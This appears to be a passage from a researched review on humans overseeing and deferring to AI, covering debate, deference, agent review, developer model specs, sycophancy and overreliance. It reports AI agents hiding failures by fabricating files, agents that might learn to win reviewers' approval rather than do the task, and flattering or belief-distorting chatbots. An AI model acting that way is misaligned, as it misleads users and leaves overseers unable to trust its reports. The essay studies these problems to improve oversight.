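The questions in the experiment were about preferences, and participants' replies had no bearing on whether the answer met the requirements. A diagnostic model could instead prompt the doctor for evidence with the question, "Did the examination find anything that isn't in the record?" She could then mention the swollen calf, which would give her good reason to put more faith in the revised diagnosis, though she should still check that the model had used that finding. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software should run extra checks on the topics its questions cover, since users are most likely to relax about those.

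### Debate and persuasion

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This helps the judge because each model has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument that she would otherwise have to find herself. For example, if a doctor is judging a debate about a diagnosis, one model might argue for pneumonia based on the X-ray. The other could reply that nobody has recorded an examination of the patient's legs, so the doctor would know to examine them next.

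In another method, also called debate, models read each other's answers and revise their own until they converge, and a judge checks the result. Collina and colleagues note that this method assumes the models act in good faith, as their own protocol does. In an adversarial debate, one side is arguing for a wrong answer, so the outcome depends on whether a false argument is easier to expose than to make convincing, which will vary with the subject and the judge. Debate should work well if the judge can see from the X-ray who is right, and badly if both arguments rest on claims she can't check. It also can't produce the right answer if the patient has asthma and neither model argues for it.

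A skilled debater can win with a bad case, and AI systems have become very skilled at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Raising more money for a charity doesn't require knowing more about it. We therefore can't explain AI's success simply by assuming that it is right more often, though these results don't show that it can persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones.

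Persuasive skill weakens an argument as evidence, just as automatic agreement weakens a chatbot's support. In this invented example, a listener who is 60% sure of a claim hears a convincing case for it:

| Speaker | Can make a convincing case for a true claim | Can make one for a false claim | Listener should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% of the time | 40% of the time | 75% |
| Highly persuasive | 95% of the time | 90% of the time | 61% |

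The second speaker is more convincing in every case, but the listener should hardly change her mind, because she would probably have heard an equally good argument if the claim were false. Experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues showed that models are vulnerable to this too.

The doctor should therefore give most weight to the parts of an argument that she can check. She can verify "Nobody has examined the legs" in a minute, and its value as evidence doesn't depend on how well the model words it.

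## When the AI is usually right, should people simply defer to it?

A doctor can check some of a model's claims in a minute, but she can't check others at all. When she can't check, and the model is right more often than she is, the simplest policy is to accept its answer every time. Many doctors would find this uncomfortable, but they would be right more often than if they always relied on their own judgement.

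### The cost of an override

Suppose every patient has either a clot or pneumonia. The model gives the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients and the doctor for 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 34 patients. The model is right about 27 of these and the doctor about seven. If she can't tell which seven, these are her options:

| When they disagree, the doctor | Right, of the 34 | Right, of all 100 |
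|---|---|---|
| always follows the model | 27 | 90 |
| overrules it half the time, at random | 17 | 80 |
| always overrules it | 7 | 70 |

Each time the doctor overrides the model, she loses about 0.6 of a correct diagnosis on average. Care and experience help only if they let her pick out the seven patients she diagnoses correctly and the model doesn't, and a better model makes this harder. If the model were right about 97 patients, she would be right in only two of 31 disagreements.

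Lie detection comes close to a case where the AI is usually right and people are not, because most people spot lies no better than chance. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector that participants knew to be either 54% or 89% accurate. Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely, but their involvement either made its judgements worse or had no effect. They departed most from its most confident verdicts, especially when it called an account a lie, partly because they overestimated their own ability to detect lies.

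### Do people and AI do better together?

Most people have at least some idea of when an AI is wrong, but they also sometimes override it when it is right. To find out whether the good overrides make up for the mistaken ones, researchers have to compare the person and AI working together with whichever of them does better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which counts in standard deviations. A negative value means that the pair did worse than the better of the two alone:

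| Experiments | g |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, though it differed from the loss for decisions by a statistically significant amount. People with AI did much better than people without it (g = 0.64), but when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

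Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment probably had some luck, so an equally good pair would tend to score lower. This bias can't easily explain a loss as large as the one for stronger AIs.

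Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and human-AI pairs again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). But fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone, so the estimate of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they excluded preprints, so their results lag behind the newest models. The shortfall seems to persist with generative AI, but there is no good evidence that it has grown.

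Results differ across recent individual studies. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those working with a model scored 82% or 85% on diagnostic cases, depending on whether the clinician or the model gave the first opinion. Those using conventional resources scored 75%, and the model alone scored 90%. The difference between the model alone and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, so the clinicians may not have reduced the model's accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it.

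Two studies found gains from combining people with AI, even though the AI was stronger than unaided people. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with AI generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided reviewers, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, while people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question, with perfect hindsight, would have given about 75%. The people rarely overruled the AIs, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers.

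A person may also improve an AI's draft without being the better writer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study at one hospital, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by physicians scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of those by AI alone. A doctor can keep a draft's good sentences and fix the bad ones, but has to accept or reject the model's answer whole when choosing between two diagnoses.

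### When overrides pay off

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person working with a more accurate AI will beat the AI alone on questions with two possible answers. Suppose a doctor never changes an answer that she and the model agree on. Her final answers then differ from the model's only when she overrules it. Each right override adds one correct answer and each wrong one removes one, so the pair beats the model if and only if more than half of her overrides are right. If the doctor is more accurate than the model, the pair beats her alone if and only if more than half of her switches to the model's answer are right.

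They tested their framework on seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. These are two of them, partly by our arithmetic:

| | Knee MRI scans | Videos of colon lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Disagreements | 507 | 2,572 |
| Doctor kept own answer | 440 | 1,205 |
| Doctor was right to keep it | 202 (46%) | 954 (79%) |

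Doctor-AI pairs beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven datasets. In all three, the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, where the AI was more accurate, only 39% to 49% of the doctors' overrides of the AI were right.

In the four datasets where pairs failed, Campagner and colleagues found that doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The doctors corrected the AI often, but in the wrong cases. This doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation for the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

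Deferring to the AI would have raised the radiologists' accuracy on the MRI scans from 77% to 80%. But at least one of them, the radiologist or the AI, was right in 95% of cases, so deferring would have given up most of the possible improvement. Deferring is the best policy only for someone who can't learn to choose between the two answers.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

A doctor is most likely to choose well if she has evidence that the model lacks, such as the swollen calf, but the decision procedure must also use that evidence. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare two approaches, one that combines the person's and the model's judgements and one that uses software to assign each case to either the person or the model.

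A model might be right 80% of the time for a group of patients whose records look alike. Their doctor finds a telling sign in 30% of them, and her diagnosis is then right 95% of the time. Without the sign she is right 60% of the time, so her average is 70.5%. Software that chooses between the doctor and the model using only the records would send every patient to the model, and 80% would get the right diagnosis. If the doctor took over whenever she found the sign, and the model was equally accurate with and without it, 84.5% would get the right diagnosis (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80%).

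Nalisnick and colleagues prove that software can't generally avoid this loss if it can't see what the person knows. Combining the doctor's judgement with the model's avoids the loss in principle, because her answer carries some of her evidence. But if she and the model share evidence, a simple combination counts that evidence twice.

People can make the same mistake. Say a blood test multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four, and a swollen calf divides them by six. A doctor who starts at even odds and knows both facts should reach odds of 4/6, or a 40% chance of pneumonia. The model uses only the blood test and reports 80%. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies her odds by four again and arrives at 73%, so correct advice has led her away from the more likely diagnosis.

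*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences of this error mathematically. When a person and an AI share little evidence, advice helps her even if she counts the shared evidence twice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger AI improves them. With a lot of overlap, deciding with advice is never the best option, so she should work alone while the AI is weak and leave the decision to it once it is strong. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

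That conclusion depends on people continuing to double-count. The doctor in this example can avoid the mistake by asking which findings the model used. The result is therefore a good reason to show her the model's inputs, since she may double-count without them.

### What accuracy leaves out

If people defer to an AI only because it is usually right, they assume that all mistakes are equally serious and that each decision can be judged separately. The main arguments against deference are objections to one or both of these assumptions, but some are supported by much better evidence than others.

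The argument against deferring because rare errors can be costly depends on how likely those errors are and how much harm they do. In the first example, the doctor is right in only seven of 34 disagreements. So if the model diagnoses pneumonia and she diagnoses a clot, the chance of a clot is about 21%, assuming she is right equally often when the diagnoses are reversed. She should still order a scan if missing a clot is more than about four times as bad as scanning someone unnecessarily. Setting the model to report a clot at a lower probability would often have the same effect. The doctor is needed to catch dangers that the model can't detect, but she may be bad at spotting them if she rarely sees them.

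As a matter of principle, a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis deserves an explanation and someone who must answer for it. The EU's AI Act also makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But someone can be responsible for a decision without making it alone or overruling the model. A hospital, for example, could take responsibility for the model's diagnoses. Making a doctor sign for diagnoses she can't check would instead give patients someone to blame without protecting them any better.

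Some experimental evidence supports maintaining people's unaided skills in case an AI becomes unavailable, since people can perform worse soon after losing access to one. How much skill professionals lose over years is still unclear, and practising on current patients can mean misdiagnosing some of them. If a doctor treats 5% of her patients without the model and is 20 points less accurate with them, she makes one fewer correct diagnosis per 100 patients. If this practice makes her 10 points more accurate when the model is unavailable, which happens 2% of the time, she gains only 0.2 correct diagnoses per 100. Preparing for breakdowns would not justify the extra errors by itself, though the practice might be worthwhile if it also helped her catch the model's errors. She could avoid most of the extra errors by practising on old cases with known outcomes.

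Some questions have no right answer, so a model can't be more accurate about them than a person. A dying patient may have to choose between a few more months of life and more comfort. The model might predict the effects of each treatment better than any doctor, and the patient could reasonably defer to it about those effects, but the predictions don't determine which outcome the patient should prefer. This reason not to defer would hold even if the model never made a factual mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly accept that outperforming the AI is the wrong test where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation, or where an AI's values differ from people's.

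The last reply is that people who consult the same model may end up thinking alike. Suppose 21 researchers each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. If all 21 defer to a model that is right 90% of the time, each researcher becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from about 97% to 90%. They will also all agree when the model is wrong, so no disagreement will prompt them to check the answer.

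Real experts share training and sources, so a vote among them would gain less than this. There is some evidence of the loss of diversity in creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective work less diverse. Whether diagnoses or scientific judgements become similar enough to cause serious harm is a separate question. One remedy is for people to record their own answers before they consult the model, as the first doctor does in the hybrid confirmation tree. Each person can then defer to the model when acting, while the group keeps the independent answers.

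### Reviewing an agent's work

The doctor in these examples has examined the patient and can form her own view. But when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, such as rewriting a program, a person often sees only the result or a series of requests for approval. That person has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's, so they can't use disagreement as a warning.

People are especially tempted to defer to an AI agent that is usually right. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 99.5% chance of being sound. There is a 63% chance that at least one step is faulty. A person who approves every request without reading it will still be right 99.5% of the time. That record looks excellent, but a single faulty step could delete a customer database.

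Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents produce plans, messages and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and people who get frequent approval requests learn to stop paying attention. Because the agent does the work, its overseer also gets less of the practice she needs to recognise mistakes. In 1983, Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moment when she must take over.

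They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired reviewer who accepts confident, easily skimmed summaries will help train agents to produce more of them. The agents would then get better at getting approval, but not necessarily at the task.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. The most relevant research it cites found that experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research found that agents sometimes hid failures, for example by fabricating files, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's report can miss those failures. Programmers have also complained publicly that approving an agent's steps is dull and makes it hard to concentrate.

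This is good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch most errors. The evidence that reviewing agents causes lasting harm is much weaker. It comes largely from studies of chatbots and earlier automation, including the small EEG study of essay writers. The training loop is only a hypothesis. To test the main claim, researchers would have to assign some professionals to supervise agents and others to do the same work themselves, then compare how well each group detects errors several months later.

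People may also adapt to AI, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Mistakes are more serious when an agent acts, but people may still be able to learn which ones to expect.

A company can measure how well its reviewers are doing without settling this dispute. One of the paper's proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's work. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, she probably misses about 40% of similar real errors, and the company can shorten her shifts or add a second reviewer. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and staff may reasonably object if managers use the results to judge their performance.

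Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions so that people can review them together. If only four of the 200 steps could do serious damage, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes, whereas spending even 30 seconds on every step would take 100 minutes. People can also contribute before the agent starts. A programmer who knows that one customer still depends on an old feature should tell the agent then, because she may not notice a single deleted file among hundreds of changes.

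## What do developers ask of their models, and what happens in everyday use?

A programmer reviewing an agent's work often has little information beyond the agent's own summary, so it matters whether that summary mentions any failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document about how they want their models to behave, including when a model is unsure, when it disagrees with a user, and when its help could make someone dependent on it.

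### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude’s Constitution* for Anthropic, which published it on 21 January 2026. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. These are their positions on four points:

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
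|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | Claude should be "calibrated" | The model should be truthful about what it is uncertain about |
| Disagreeing with users | Claude should not be "sycophantic" | The model should not guess at a viewpoint that the user wants to hear |
| Letting users reason for themselves | Claude should preserve the user's autonomy | The model should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose |
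| Help that creates dependence | Reliance is fine if the person would "endorse" it "on reflection" | The model should help users reflect without "substituting its own judgment" |

Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to treat uncertainty in much the same way. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists calibration among the parts of honesty that Anthropic asks for. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's idea of honesty covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Anthropic also warns against "hedge-everything" help and treats excessive caution as a real drawback, so Claude should express doubt only where there is a reason for it.

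Anthropic says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI lets users ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks users want to hear. A user who tells ChatGPT they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. This guidance addresses the selective use of facts, which shifted opinions more than flattery did in several experiments.

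But an instruction not to flatter doesn't specify how much a model should change its answer when a user objects. A model could follow the instruction by ignoring both the doctor's insistence and the swollen calf she mentioned.

The two documents also differ in how they guide a model. Anthropic mostly explains its values and relies on Claude's judgement, with a few fixed rules. It accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI gives each principle a level of authority. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, users can explicitly override a user-level principle, while context alone can override a guideline.

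These levels can matter a great deal. The February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made avoiding sycophancy a user-level principle but expressing uncertainty only a guideline. If someone kept asking for short, definite answers, the model might have dropped its hedges without being explicitly asked to, even though an impatient reader may need them most.

### Help that a person would endorse on reflection

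Anthropic's constitution for Claude judges dependence by whether the person would approve of it after some thought. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can supply it. If they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. The constitution also says Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

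OpenAI is more worried about a model that decides what people really want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can help them consider whether they will regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. Clubic describes another example, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and place the order if they confirm.

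That question is a small cognitive forcing function. Because the user chose it, it avoids de Jong's concern about who decides which people need help with thinking.

Most people never give such an instruction. Suppose a student pastes in a maths problem the night before a deadline. That evening, she would probably endorse getting the full solution. A month later, in an exam without the chatbot, she might wish it had given her a hint. Neither principle settles which of these judgements should count. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

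### How a document changes a model

Developers have to train a model to follow the rules they publish. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings used in training. This could weaken the tendency to agree with users that models learn from human ratings, but only if the model comparing the answers doesn't itself rate agreement too highly.

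Anthropic describes its current constitution as crucial to training and admits that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on the spec's principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Developers also use these documents to write tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model, includes an evaluation of "Constitutional Adherence". It covers seven themes, including honesty, according to hugobowne's *Claude’s Constitution*, a third-party summary.

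System cards can report sycophancy as a single score. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported a score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. That is a large improvement by the company's own measure. But as with a test that counts only how often a model gives in without good reason, a model could get a better score by becoming stubborn, and Shapira and colleagues' independent tests of Claude Opus 5 showed signs of this.

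Outsiders can test models against the published rules too. In *SpecEval* (2025), researchers generated prompts to test more than 100 statements from developers' guidelines and had AI models judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The main comparison used each developer's own models as judges, so a company can't easily dismiss the failures as an outsider's misreading. But a judge from the same developer may overlook the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

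Even a perfect score on such tests would reflect only what the model writes. A model can follow the rule by stating its uncertainty correctly, but users who ignore that statement will be no better at catching the model's errors.

### Study modes

Some chatbots have a mode meant to keep users thinking. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. In these modes, the chatbot asks questions and gives hints before it offers a full solution.

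A study mode partly solves the problem of the student with a deadline, because she tells the model that she wants to learn when she switches it on. But she can switch it off just as easily when she gets stuck. Students who choose to use it are also likely to be more diligent than those who don't, so a company can't show that it works by comparing the two groups' grades.

Randomised trials of similar tools are more informative. The scaffolded tutor in Bastani and colleagues' school trial prevented most of the harm that came with unrestricted access, and its users did about as well in the later exam as students who had no AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 students in British schools, had a more positive result. Some students chatted with a human tutor, and others with an AI tutor whose messages a human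 checked before sending. On the first problem of the next topic, students with the AI tutor were right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor.

The trial was exploratory, and it tested a supervised tutor in a classroom, which is very different from a chatbot that a teenager uses alone. The trial shows that a model can help students without leaving them worse at the next problem, but a company would need to randomly assign people to its own study mode to find out whether ordinary users get the same benefit.

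### How often do people question an answer?

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how people respond to AI in ordinary use, rather than in experiments where a researcher sets the task. It covered 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 conversations, all from before November 2025. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. People had shared some of the conversations publicly, and the rest came from people who had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT chats.

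The researchers used a language model to sort the users' messages. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. The model sorted those replies into three groups:

- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asks for a source, a reason or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"
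- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer or offers a different one.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The rate was 30.3% in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the others. The lower figure could be closer to normal use, because people may be more likely to share a conversation in which they caught a chatbot making a mistake. However, people who let researchers read their chats aren't typical either.

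When the model labelled a reply as checking or challenging, a human reviewer agreed about nine times in ten. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Conversations also vary widely around this average. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% of answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were almost three times as likely to be in this group as those that began with a request for writing help (14.0% compared with 5.2%). This makes sense because a crash makes an error in a program easier to notice than a false sentence in an essay.

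Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. So there is little sign that questioning one answer makes a person much more sceptical of the next. Some people question more from the start, or people question more on some subjects.

### Sources that users can't open

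Biswas and Lin also looked at what users could verify in the chatbots' answers. About 31.9% of answers contained an appeal to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small check, a third of the appeals to authority were false detections. After correcting for that, there were about 16 appeals for every web address.

The gap users saw was probably smaller, because the saved records don't always preserve the links that a product displayed. Chatbots that search the web have also become more common. But the result still matters for designing tests of transparency, because a model that earned credit for sounding well sourced could improve its score by mentioning experts more often.

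Users were slightly more likely to question an answer when it expressed uncertainty. If they would normally check 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 11. Challenges rose by only 4%. When answers to technical questions expressed uncertainty, users checked them more and challenged them less. This is roughly what a developer would hope for, since the user is asking for reasons instead of guessing at a correction.

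These associations may not be causal, because a chatbot is more likely to express uncertainty about hard questions, where people may have questioned the answer anyway. The features of an answer also predicted very poorly what the user would do next, scoring 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation did a little better, at 0.592.

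### What chat logs can't show

We can't tell from the 28.7% figure whether people rely on chatbots too much or are admirably sceptical. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users question 287. The logs would show the same rate whether users questioned all 100 wrong answers because they were very good at spotting errors, or only about 29 because they questioned answers at random.

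To tell these apart, researchers would have to know which answers were right, what the user believed beforehand (as in the judge-advisor design), and what happened after the conversation ended. Someone who checked a textbook without saying so would count as accepting the answer, and so would someone who sent one more message and then ignored the advice.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but it doesn't verify the answer, because the user is still relying on the same model. Given how badly Tran's models responded to repeated questions and bare objections, some of the checking in these logs may have left people with worse answers than they started with.

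### Conversations that people liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious problems in their own company's logs. They used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation could distort what the user believed, valued or did. In a typical severe case, Claude might enthusiastically confirm someone's belief that others were persecuting them, or write an emotional message to a partner that the user then sent word for word.

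Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a potential distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, which is enough to affect many people when a product has millions of users. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

Users gave a thumbs-up to these potentially harmful conversations more often than to others. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, and some users expressed regret. Ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. This is what we would expect, since these users, unlike those who regretted sending a message, wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

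The word "potential" matters because the classifiers judged text, so they couldn't establish that a user's beliefs had changed or that Claude had caused the change. Someone who already believed in a conspiracy might have left the conversation just as convinced. The few users who rate their conversations may also be unusual. Anthropic was also reporting on its own model, and outsiders can't check the private conversations behind the study, though the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

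### Who pays for agreement?

These ratings point to a conflict of interest. A company that trains or selects its models using users' immediate approval will tend to reward some of the conversations that leave people worse off. Users enjoy being agreed with at the time, and any harm comes later, often where the company doesn't measure it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. In a statement quoted in an online copy of a Verge report, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

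Anthropic writes in its constitution that it doesn't want Claude to be engaging the way attention-seeking apps are. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they are better off for it. It also writes that commercial success is central to its mission. These two aims are compatible if users can tell which chatbot is better for them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, people thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased.

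Commercial pressure doesn't always favour agreement. A software company that pays for a coding agent will notice if it approves faulty code, and a hospital has to deal with misdiagnoses. OpenAI also reversed its update within days, after many users mocked the model's flattery in public. So commercial pressure can correct errors that customers notice and flattery that embarrasses the developer. It is much less likely to correct a chatbot that calmly selects the facts a user wants to hear, or one that gives a student quick answers but leaves them unprepared for the exam.

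### Measuring overreliance before and after release

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance should become central to language model research and deployment. They trace the risk to a combination of how the model behaves, how the product presents its answers, and the biases people bring to those answers. Developers therefore can't measure overreliance by testing the model alone.

Before release, a developer could give people realistic tasks with the finished product, plant some errors in its answers, and record how often they accept the wrong answers and reject the right ones. It would also need to count how often the model makes such errors in normal use. Here is an invented comparison of an old model with two possible replacements:

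| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers that people accept | Accepted errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| New model A | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| New model B | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

People overrely on both new models more than on the old one. Model A is still an improvement because it makes so few errors. Model B is more accurate than the old model, but people end up with more errors when they use it, an effect that a benchmark of the model's accuracy would not measure.

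After release, people use a product for longer than the tests lasted and for purposes nobody tested. Logs can help a company find subjects where users rarely question an answer. It could then ask a group of volunteers what they did with the answers, check whether those answers were right, and occasionally test the volunteers without the model. It could also give a study mode or a new way of showing uncertainty to some of them at random, to learn whether it helps. An independent group should run at least some of these tests, because the company would otherwise decide whether to publish evidence against its own product.
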